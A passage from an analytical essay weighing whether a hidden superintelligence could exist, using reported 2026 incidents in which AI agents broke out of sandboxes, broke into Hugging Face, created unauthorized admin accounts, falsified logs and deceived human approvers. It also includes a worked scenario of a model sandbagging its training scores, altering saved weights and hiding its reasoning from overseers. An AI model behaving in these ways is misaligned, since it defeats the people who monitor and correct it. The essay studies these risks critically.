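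OpenAI took 69 days from the first note to understand what its agents were doing. That was nine days after the break-in, less than the 14-day median that Mandiant reports for ordinary intrusions. The longer figure matters more for the hidden superintelligence claim because people saw the activity several times and explained it as a side effect of their own test. An operator could make the same mistake about a hidden AI whose load looked like an internal project.

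OpenAI also took nine days to find every running version of its own model, even though it was searching urgently. It reported that all work on this family of models was shut down by July 23, then found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. These agents had made no effort to be quiet, though, and a system trying to stay hidden would have to avoid crashing the servers it was using.

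Developers took longer to notice other incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. The earliest happened in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it for at least eleven weeks. Sophos credits Anthropic with auditing itself, while Simonnet counts the case as one the company failed to detect. Both descriptions are fair, because nobody noticed the incidents at the time but the records were good enough to show them later. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn about the Medicare case.

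### Attempts at disguise

Some of the agents also tried to cover up their actions. In the Hugging Face case, they looked for ways to edit or delete the records of their work, and they found a technique that made it look as though they had run a different command. METR found successful falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but both describe agents trying to fool an automated grader. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and the agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning.

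The UK case is more worrying because the agents tried to deceive people. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models under test tried to trick people into putting malicious code into a public software project. Most of this came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* reports that a model created false accounts to get a person to approve its work, and reasoned that waiting a few minutes before posting from one of them would look more believable. Agents then wiped evidence of what they had done, according to Fortune (2026). ROME used a simpler disguise, giving its mining programs a name that made them look like a system update, according to SC Media.

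So present-day agents can disguise their activity without being told to, which supports one part of the hidden superintelligence claim. The claim also requires an AI with a goal that disclosure would threaten, and in most of these cases disclosure threatened only a test result.

Some critics reject the word "rogue". Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the agents which entered government databases did unexpected things nobody had forbidden. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra similarly says that the agents communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it in training. OpenAI's own findings partly support Misra. The company had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and the habit spread to improvised channels. Training also rewarded solutions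 that involved probing systems the agents weren't supposed to touch, and this probing became more common as training went on.

Higgins's argument doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had tried to keep those agents off the internet and many of them recognized that the attack was outside their task. But the critics are right that the behavior has an ordinary explanation that requires no secret purpose, let alone an intelligence far above the human level.

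### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Headlines in 2026 used "escaped" for many kinds of events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four of them. Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to someone else's system. Breaking out means leaving the environment meant to contain the AI. The third type, full escape, corresponds to the escaped copy in the hidden superintelligence claim. The fourth is infiltration by an AI that is already an insider. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that the first two had happened and that the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

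OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and then broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's and Google's models only had to break in, because the people who set up their tests had left internet access open by mistake.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and relayed their traffic through a customer's program on Modal, a commercial cloud service. But the model that wrote those commands kept running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping the model. No agent is reported to have bought computing power or set up an independent copy of itself, so the agents never met the main conditions for supporting themselves.

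ROME comes closest to being an exception. It used its developers' chips to mine cryptocurrency, which could in principle pay for other machines, and opened a connection to an outside computer. PJ Media quotes the developers as saying that nobody had prompted it to do either. The developers caught it because the mining and the attempts to reach internal systems set off security alerts, much as Amazon's engineers caught human miners.

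Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's own computing in July. OpenAI's report partly supports this. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the download service and then take over a cluster. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The access had outlasted the agents that first gained it, with no program running in between. An AI with that much control of a cluster could perhaps have started a copy of a model there. But these agents were still working on a test, and their activity set off the alert that exposed everything else.

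The cases disclosed since October are milder. On November 18, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company tentatively attributed the behavior to training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, according to Hindustan Times. By then, headlines were also mixing real break-ins with other kinds of story. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's stories into four kinds, one of which is a controlled Anthropic study that used a decoy.

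### Amodei's botnet forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that something much larger could happen soon. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported on Amodei's essay of September 12, which called for the industry to slow down. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, which mentions the essay in connection with November's technology outages, quotes its central warning that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

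This is a forecast of what a future swarm could do, with a window from March to September 2027. It doesn't imply that such a swarm already exists.

Security experts were divided. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, points to the cost. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices almost for free, but a swarm of AI agents also needs models and the computing power to run them. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, while running an open model requires someone to supply the chips. Others in the article thought that a swarm could do great harm without taking over everything, for instance by compromising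 a few widely used software suppliers.

Anthropic answered the objection about computing on October 12. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, the company had tested models with 30 billion weights or fewer and found that they could already do many of the tasks that self-replication requires. The models copied themselves across a simplified test network but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested that such models could pool the computing power of cheap household devices. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that getting a small model to work on inexpensive televisions does not amount to a security crisis.

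The experiment weakens Lee's objection, at least for small models. At one byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 30 gigabytes, about a thirtieth the size of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. But because the model is so much smaller, the result is poor evidence that a superintelligence could run on household devices. A botnet that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would also be very easy to notice. Amodei's warning is about an AI that people couldn't remove, which is a different problem from an AI they haven't found.

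### The cases nobody has found

We can count only the incidents that were discovered, and we can't tell from them what share of all incidents they represent. Ten known incidents would imply two or three missed ones if investigators catch four out of five, but about ninety if they catch one in ten.

Companies appear to have been catching too few incidents. Anthropic looked through its old runs only after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta learned of its case from a partner. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behavior and announced a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* cites an Axios report that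 companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of those may turn out to be minor, so the figure doesn't show how many break-ins occurred, but it suggests that the short list of public cases is incomplete.

The searches so far are also much better at finding break-ins than escaped copies. Anthropic could review 141,006 runs because it had their transcripts, but a copy running on somebody else's machines would leave no new transcripts with its developer. The existing transcripts might still record the escape, since a model under test would have to reach its own weights and move them out before the logging stopped. A thorough review that finds no such attempt is therefore real evidence against an escape from the runs it covers. That evidence is weaker if agents can falsify parts of their transcripts, and it doesn't apply to a developer that doesn't keep or read its logs.

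The undiscovered cases probably also include a larger share of careful agents than the discovered ones, because careless agents get caught more often. I don't think this helps the hidden superintelligence claim very much, because an agent doesn't have to be superintelligent to go unnoticed for a few months. Claude went unnoticed from April to July, and no one has reported that it was trying to hide.

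## Would a superintelligence stay hidden?

The AI agents that went unnoticed for months in 2026 mostly did so because nobody was looking. A hidden superintelligence would need a reason to hide, and would have to keep hiding for as long as it existed, even from people who suspect it. silverjaanus thinks we probably wouldn't learn of such a system until it had secured its own survival and no longer depended on any data center, company or government. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

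1. The system has a goal that it is still working toward.
2. People could stop it from reaching that goal by switching it off or retraining it.
3. They probably would if they learned what it was.
4. It therefore does better by hiding until they can no longer stop it.

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because a system that tries to prove theorems and one that tries to make money both fail once that happens. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that people who find that an AI has goals they didn't intend will often shut it down or modify it, so an AI that wants to avoid this generally won't want them to find out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it "self-defeating" for an AI to reveal such goals while humans still control its shutdown.

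Staying hidden to prepare is worthwhile only if a system is good enough at hiding to keep the risk of discovery low. Suppose a system that reveals itself today has a 50 percent chance of getting its way, that a year of preparation would raise this to 90 percent, and that discovery during the year means failure. If the risk of discovery is 1 percent each month, a system that waits has a 0.99^12 × 0.9, or about 80 percent, chance of success. If the monthly risk is 5 percent, its chance is about 49 percent, slightly lower than if it acted at once.

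In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, Dyson (2015) wrote, "Real artificial intelligence will be intelligent enough to not reveal itself." He added that things will go better if people have faith rather than proof. The remark comes at the end of a short essay on the difference between digital and analog computing, and Dyson doesn't argue for it there. It concerns only the ability to hide, and a system with that ability might have no reason to use it. It is also unclear what could refute the remark, since anyone could answer that an AI that revealed itself wasn't a real one.

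### Hiding goals and hiding abilities

The best-known version of the argument is the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to reshape the world according to its own goals. An AI's good behavior while it is weak would be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

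Bostrom also describes a takeover in four phases, summarized in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to his book. First, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. Second, the system takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. Third, in the "covert preparation" phase, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly. A reader's summary of the same chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), says that the AI may hide its intentions during the covert phase to avoid a shutdown, and that by the last phase it may be so capable that it no longer needs to hide them.

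In both accounts, the AI hides its *goals*, but its developers know that it exists and can watch it get smarter. The hidden superintelligence claim requires an AI to hide its abilities or its existence, which is a different and in some ways worse strategy. A superintelligence that showed what it could do and seemed friendly would be given chips, money and trust that a hidden one would have to steal or earn under a false name.

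Yampolskiy's argument for a patient AI also doesn't show that a superintelligence would stay hidden, because the people in his scenario know about the AI and choose to rely on it. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, he points out that an AI may be functionally immortal, so it could spend decades building trust and making people depend on it for infrastructure, security and important decisions.

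Someone who believes in a hidden superintelligence therefore has to explain why it would give up these advantages. The best answer is probably that even a friendly-looking superintelligence would frighten governments into closing or seizing the project. That is plausible, but the reason to hide then depends on how the AI expects governments to react, and no longer applies to an AI with almost any goal.

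A treacherous turn doesn't have to involve a long deception. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI meant to make its sponsor happy is sincerely helpful until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Before then, it has no hidden plan. Carlsmith calls the deliberate version "strategic betrayal", and only that version supports the claim. Bostrom also says an AI might accept its own shutdown because it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals.

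The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US program on tampered AI models, describes attempts to produce a treacherous turn in agents that learned by trial and error in a simple simulated environment. A signal or another agent stood in for the human observer, and the rewards favored a treacherous turn. The training never produced one, although the team could easily plant one by tampering with the training data or by having agents imitate examples. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because such simple agents probably can't reason about an observer's intentions. Larger models can, and some have deliberately underperformed in tests where a high score had unwelcome consequences.

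### Whether it has anything to protect

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't think an intelligent machine has to have a drive to survive. He argues that people's drive comes from evolution, and machines didn't evolve that way. If he is right, a superintelligence might reveal what it was if someone asked.

The usual reply, which Stuart Russell has often made, is that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if somebody switches it off. The robot can treat the off switch as an obstacle without fearing death, but only if it pursues its goal over some period and understands that a shutdown would interfere. A chatbot that answers one question and then retains nothing has little to gain by running for longer.

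The agents of 2026 partly support the reply. Nobody had given them a survival instinct, but they tried to falsify records because an honest record might have made them fail the test. Their goal ended with the test, however. An AI would need a goal that lasts for years to stay hidden that long, and nobody has shown that a known model has one. Developers are trying to build agents that work on longer projects, so this objection may become weaker.

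### How long it would need to hide

An AI that can stay hidden from every developer, cloud operator and government may be powerful enough that it doesn't need to hide. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. Hiding worldwide would take strategizing, social manipulation and hacking. A system with all three at that level would have much less to fear from discovery, so it shouldn't need to hide for long.

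The best reason to expect a superintelligence to stay hidden for a long time is that, however well it planned, it would still need people to make chips, repair cables and keep the power on. Noah Smith's conditions for an AI takeover included highly capable robots and a production chain that runs without people, and neither exists yet. Because factories take time to build, a superintelligence might be able to hide easily today but still need human workers for years.

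The reading group quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. If so, a superintelligence might have to hide indefinitely because it could never win. That would make a long hidden period easier to explain, but would also make the system much less dangerous.

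### The argument that we would already be dead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky says in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that people won't get to learn from their mistakes with such a system "because everyone is already dead". *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, which excerpts his *Time* article, contains the same point. He is explaining why engineers would get no second try, but the premise also suggests an argument against a hidden superintelligence. If a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests would kill everyone soon after it appeared, then probably none has existed for long, because people are still alive.

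The strength of this argument depends on what "soon" means. Suppose half of all such systems would strike within three months, and the risk of a strike stays constant. Only one in sixteen would still be waiting after a year, so a year of survival would be good evidence against such a system. If half would wait at least ten years, 93 percent would still be waiting after the first year, and survival would be almost no evidence. The argument is therefore weak against Yampolskiy's patient AI. It is also weak against a superintelligence that appeared last week, and it doesn't apply to a friendly one.

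Our survival is some evidence against a hostile superintelligence that acts quickly. One objection is that survival can't be evidence, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie answered a similar objection with the example of a prisoner who survives a large firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

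Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developer, gathers power in secret, and eventually causes a pandemic that leaves humanity dependent on it for help. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the story a "sci-fi parable" about one possible future. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. They could also have had Sable become superintelligent almost at once, so the length of its hidden period is partly a storytelling choice.

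AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage from the story in which Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". In November 2026, Claude helped prove the hypothesis, which made news worldwide. This is fairly good evidence that Claude was not following Sable's strategy, but weak evidence about any other system.

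### Rivals

A hidden superintelligence might have more to fear from another superintelligence than from people. AI companies are trying to build one, so the hidden system would have a strong reason to stop them.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody argues that an AGI would wipe out its rivals in a single strike and make the damage look like an ordinary technical failure. The essay lists possible signs of such a conflict: advanced AI projects that fail beyond recovery for no apparent reason, unexplained surges in chip use or electricity demand, and a gradual breakdown of AI research.

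The leading AI companies kept announcing stronger models in 2026, so AI research did not break down. OpenAI did shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so over reported safety concerns.

Rivals also make it harder for a hidden AI to wait for decades. Suppose it runs no risk of discovery, but each month there is a 3 percent chance that some company creates a rival the hidden AI can't control. Its chance of getting through ten years without such a rival is 0.97^120, or about 2.6 percent.

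Perhaps the hidden system could coexist with its rivals. According to A. Nobody, it could not, because a single AI bent on destroying the others would force them all to strike first. That conclusion is hasty, because an attack that failed to destroy every backup could expose the attacker, and a hidden AI is trying to avoid exposure. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, on the book's website, that it doesn't much matter to humanity whether one AI or a group of them takes power. It would matter to the hidden AI, which would have to share power with each newcomer or fight it.

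A believer can also reply that the hidden system is steering AI development or using it. Sable does something like this in the story, where it makes sure its developer's next, smaller model turns out exactly as it wants. A real hidden system might benefit if companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers that it could later take over. Continued progress in AI would then be consistent with its motive for hiding.

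This reply makes the claim less probable, because it requires the system to influence every company that might build a rival, including companies in competing countries. If the system has an independent 80 percent chance of controlling each of five companies, its chance of controlling all five is only 33 percent. Assuming independence may make that figure too low, since the skills that work at one company would probably work at the next. But even if the chances are correlated, the extra requirement can't make the claim more likely.

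The reply also makes the claim harder to test. If the AI might be either sabotaging its rivals or quietly helping them, both a collapse in AI research and steady progress would fit the claim. A mysterious failure at an AI company would then be only weak evidence that the AI exists.

### The first moments

An AI would have had to start hiding before it became superintelligent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists deceiving people, understanding one's own circumstances, and planning strategically as the basic abilities needed for a long deception. An AI that was mediocre at any of these would probably make mistakes, and one that improved gradually would do so while its developers were observing it.

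Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, argued in a reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their website that their argument doesn't require such a gap, although their best guess is that there is one, like the gap between chimpanzees and humans. They compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 130 after 100 generations, but at 1.02 they grow to more than 7,000.

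The gap matters even more for the hidden superintelligence claim than for the book, because without a gap we would expect many clumsy attempts at hiding before the first perfect one. People have found clumsy attempts, such as those by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This fits gradual improvement, and if improvement is gradual, the next few attempts should also be detectable.

If AI abilities grew very quickly, there could still be few attempts at hiding for people to discover. *The Problem* argues that developers can redesign and update digital systems quickly, and that AIs could use this to improve themselves in a feedback loop. An AI might then spend only days being clever enough to want to hide but not clever enough to do it well.

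### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a model passes human level halfway through a 145-day training run like the one described earlier, and nobody at the company expects it. The staff watch the training scores, save a copy of the weights every few hours, and test the model every day.

To stay hidden, the model would have to understand that it is in training, that people are checking its abilities, and that it has just passed a level they would care about. It would have to work this out again on every task, because each attempt starts from scratch. Unless it can save notes, only its weights carry anything over between attempts, and the training procedure controls those.

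To stay hidden, a superintelligence would need to give the staff the results they expect. Suppose its test score has been rising by half a point a day and stood at 70 on Sunday. If its real ability has since jumped to 90, it still has to score about 71 on Tuesday. A score of 90 would cause excitement, and a sudden halt at 70 might look like a fault worth investigating. The model usually can't see its past scores, so it would have to guess the right level. Thousands of copies working in parallel would all have to make about the same guess, perhaps without any way to communicate.

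Training continues in the meantime, and if the procedure corrects the weights every ten seconds, it makes about 34,560 corrections between Monday noon and Friday noon. Many of these corrections favor whatever earns a higher score, so they constantly push against the habit of holding back. Sable gets around this by influencing its own training, in a way that Yudkowsky and Soares describe as much more sophisticated than anything Claude tried in 2024.

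On Thursday, an engineer compares the saved copies. A copy from Monday morning might reveal the jump if the model had not yet started to hide by then. To prevent this, the model would have to alter the stored files, which is not part of its task and could leave a record. It could avoid this by hiding from the start, but then it must have learned to hide before it passed human level.

All week, the model also has to keep its plan out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The staff could easily miss something here. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in the training of Mythos that exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the system that assigns rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model rewarded for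 its written reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good but reveals less. If experienced staff can overlook their own mistake through several models, they could overlook a model's deception too. However, a hiding model would have to adapt to new tests, which the training error did not do.

By Friday the run is only about 3 percent further along, with roughly ten weeks to go. Suppose the model has to succeed at five things: recognizing its situation, matching the expected scores, keeping the habit through training, dealing with the saved copies, and concealing its reasoning. If it has an independent 90 percent chance at each, it has a 59 percent chance of getting through the week. At 50 percent each, its chance falls to 3 percent. The lower figure seems more reasonable for a system that has only just passed human level, since even a very clever person would struggle to do all this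 without remembering the day before.

A model that became superintelligent in a single jump on Monday would be better at hiding, but a bigger jump is also harder to keep out of the training scores. Its chances of staying hidden would improve most if the company were careless. If the staff tested the model only at the end of the run and never looked at the saved copies, it could go unnoticed all week without having to deceive anyone.

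## Alleged signs in the world, and the outages of November 2026

A superintelligence hidden from its developers might still leave traces elsewhere, because it would need money, data, machines and electricity. Dyson ended his 2005 essay with a list of signs to expect from a true AI: an anomalous accumulation of wealth, an insatiable demand for information, storage and processing, an attempt to secure its own power supply, and contented people around it. AI has since absorbed large amounts of money, data and electricity, which fits the list, but people building ordinary AI products need the same things. A sign is useful only if some observation could distinguish a hidden superintelligence from the ordinary growth of the industry.

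### Wealth and information

The AI industry has created wealth unusually fast. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had taken in $96.2 billion in one quarter, 106 percent more than a year earlier. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. These sums have an ordinary explanation, since Nvidia sells chips to known companies and OpenAI's investors are betting on its future profits.

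Money that can't be traced to any person would be a better sign. Suppose an investment account beat the market for years, and investigators followed its profits through several companies without finding an owner. They would suspect a criminal first, because criminals also hide ownership. A hidden AI would become a more serious possibility if the account spent nearly everything on computing and nothing on what a person might enjoy. However, such an AI could also need too little money to attract attention, since a copy of a trillion-weight model could rent its server for about $140,000 a year.

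The demand for information was already visible in 2005, when publishers were suing Google over the book scanning that Dyson's hosts described to him. Twenty years later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. AI companies want text for training, and each wants more than its rivals have. Data that no training run used would be harder to explain, especially if it were in storage that no customer or employee had ordered. Thieves also copy data, but they usually try to sell it or demand a ransom.

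### The data-center boom

Some online writers treat the construction of data centers as a sign that a superintelligence is already running. They claim it is acquiring as much computing power as it can by convincing executives and investors that they need to build.

The scale of the construction explains why people look for a special cause. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware published that year. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Colossus 2, the 946-megawatt site, draws about as much power as 800,000 average American homes.

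The companies say they are building because customers want more AI than existing machines can supply, and there is good evidence for this. According to the French technology site Clubic, Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown about 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter, while the company had planned capacity for 10-fold growth. McKinsey found in August that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

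The companies may still be building too much. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 percent. But overbuilding wouldn't require a hidden superintelligence either, because a company that fears losing a market to its rivals has reason to build before it knows how much demand there will be.

Timing is a problem for the hidden-mind explanation. A superintelligence that started the boom must have existed before it, running on the smaller data centers of about 2022. It would have been even further ahead of the known systems than one that appeared in 2026, because GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed only software tasks of about three and a half minutes on METR's measure. A superintelligence that appeared later could have encouraged a boom already under way, but then the boom would not be evidence that it exists.

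Spending that continued despite falling demand would be more suggestive. If customers left, lenders raised their rates and the companies' own forecasts worsened, executives should eventually cancel projects. If they kept building, stubbornness and government subsidies would be more obvious explanations than a superintelligence. A large block of working chips that appeared in no company's plans, bills or internal accounts would be stronger evidence.

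Electricity raises the same issue. Technology companies are trying to secure their own supplies because new grid connections can take years and power interruptions stop paying customers' work. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner would restart. Dyson described a supply that was both uninterrupted and autonomous, but a power plant with human operators, fuel deliveries and repair crews isn't autonomous. A better match would be generators that no manager had ordered, or altered control systems that stopped staff from cutting the power.

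### Contented people

Dyson considered contented people the real sign, but this sign fits 2026 worse than the others do. Savage Minds' *The Latest Front in the Reality Wars* (2026) cites a Bentley-Gallup survey in which 39 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, while 9 percent thought it did more good than harm. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 73 percent said they would push back against an AI data center in their neighborhood.

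Dyson may have meant only the people closest to the machine. He quotes a friend who visited Google shortly before it went public and saw golden retrievers running through the lawn sprinklers, people waving, and toys everywhere. The friend found the coziness nearly overwhelming and suspected that something evil was hidden nearby. The usual explanation for such an office is that the company was rich and competing for engineers. Employees of the AI companies of 2026 don't look especially contented, given the dismissals at OpenAI.

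To distinguish Dyson's idea from the effects of good pay, one would have to find people whose lives kept improving through help with no identifiable source. For example, someone might keep getting the right job offer or medical warning from a sender no one could trace. That would be strange enough to investigate, but general happiness would not. General discontent wouldn't rule out a hidden AI, because the AI might do nothing to make people happier.

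### Six days in November

In November 2026 a run of technology failures seemed to many people like a much more dramatic sign. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* counted seven major outages between November 12 and November 17. These were the best known:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | A software defect from July, exposed by heavy load |
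| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) communications network | A new router in Arkansas that flooded the network with messages |
| November 16 | United Airlines' applications for flight crews | None reported; United saw no sign of a cybersecurity problem |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase's processing of transactions | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| November 17 | The classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance; some systems did not restart after a software patch |

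Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a Windows defect in the gateway servers that direct traffic to its email service. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* explains that the defect arrived with a July update and did no harm for more than three months. Microsoft had tested the update only on older, weaker machines, which were less susceptible. On November 12, traffic from Teams moved onto the same gateway while nearly 14 percent of its capacity was out of service, and load then peaked during the American workday.

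As the defect froze more servers, Microsoft's systems sent their users to the ones still running, which then froze too. Each remaining server had to carry about 16 percent more than usual when 14 percent were down, and would have faced about five times its normal load when 80 percent were unresponsive. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* adds that waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed servers that engineers brought back.

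Microsoft also checked whether extra traffic had caused the overload, and found that the load on each remaining server rose because so many others were unavailable. An AI secretly using the gateway could have appeared as extra traffic. However, the evidence comes only from Microsoft, which has changed its account slightly. It first said that an unrelated issue had taken the 14 percent out of service, and later that it was planned maintenance. Microsoft also sells AI agents, so it benefits from clearing them of blame.

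The evidence about the ground stop is better because the companies involved blame one another. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that communications became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. on November 13 at 17 of the FAA's 22 centers for high-altitude traffic, and that departures across the country stopped until 8:15 p.m. IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down* reports that the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

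FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford's December 1 testimony to Congress on the investigators' provisional conclusions. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. He returned on November 13, not knowing that the fiber-optic line he was connecting had a fault. When the router didn't configure itself properly, he forced the installation through, and the resulting messages spread over a backup copper line to the rest of the network.

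L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco, which makes one of them, said that L3Harris had put the other type in the wrong part of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. The maker of the other router said its product had worked as L3Harris configured it. All three companies trace the failure to the routers, though each has a strong motive to blame something else. A router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor on the same network also disrupted air traffic in November 2009, long before modern AI agents existed.

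Less is public about the other failures. United said it had fixed its problem. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an FBI official traced the Chase failure to software the bank had released earlier the same day.

The NSA said its network had suffered a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said staff had been patching serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems had not come back up as expected. Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026), relaying NBC News and other outlets, reports that the network was still at least partly down two days later and that one person said it had been unstable for weeks. The slow recovery leaves room for doubt about Clayton's explanation, but the network has no connection to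 the internet, so an AI in a commercial data center would have had no ordinary way to reach it.

AI is indirectly connected to the NSA case. The Indian Express reported that AI tools had helped researchers exploit the PHP flaws, which led agencies and companies to install patches. AI may therefore have contributed to an outage by helping people find weaknesses faster than they could safely repair them.

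### What Mullin said

On the evening of November 16, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin discussed the failures with Sean Hannity on Fox News. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) gives a detailed account. Mullin had first consulted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which he said saw no traffic that suggested a cyberattack and considered the incidents "all individually unrelated". He said he was 98 percent certain the country was not seeing a cyberattack, but did not explain how he got that figure.

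Mullin then passed on a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, who had briefed him about three hours earlier. Mullin said only that the contact wasn't Elon Musk. Vasile (2026), in *Mullin*, makes clear that Mullin was quoting this contact when he said the best-known words, "I believe that it's the SI". Mullin's own comment was that the theory "kind of makes sense to me".

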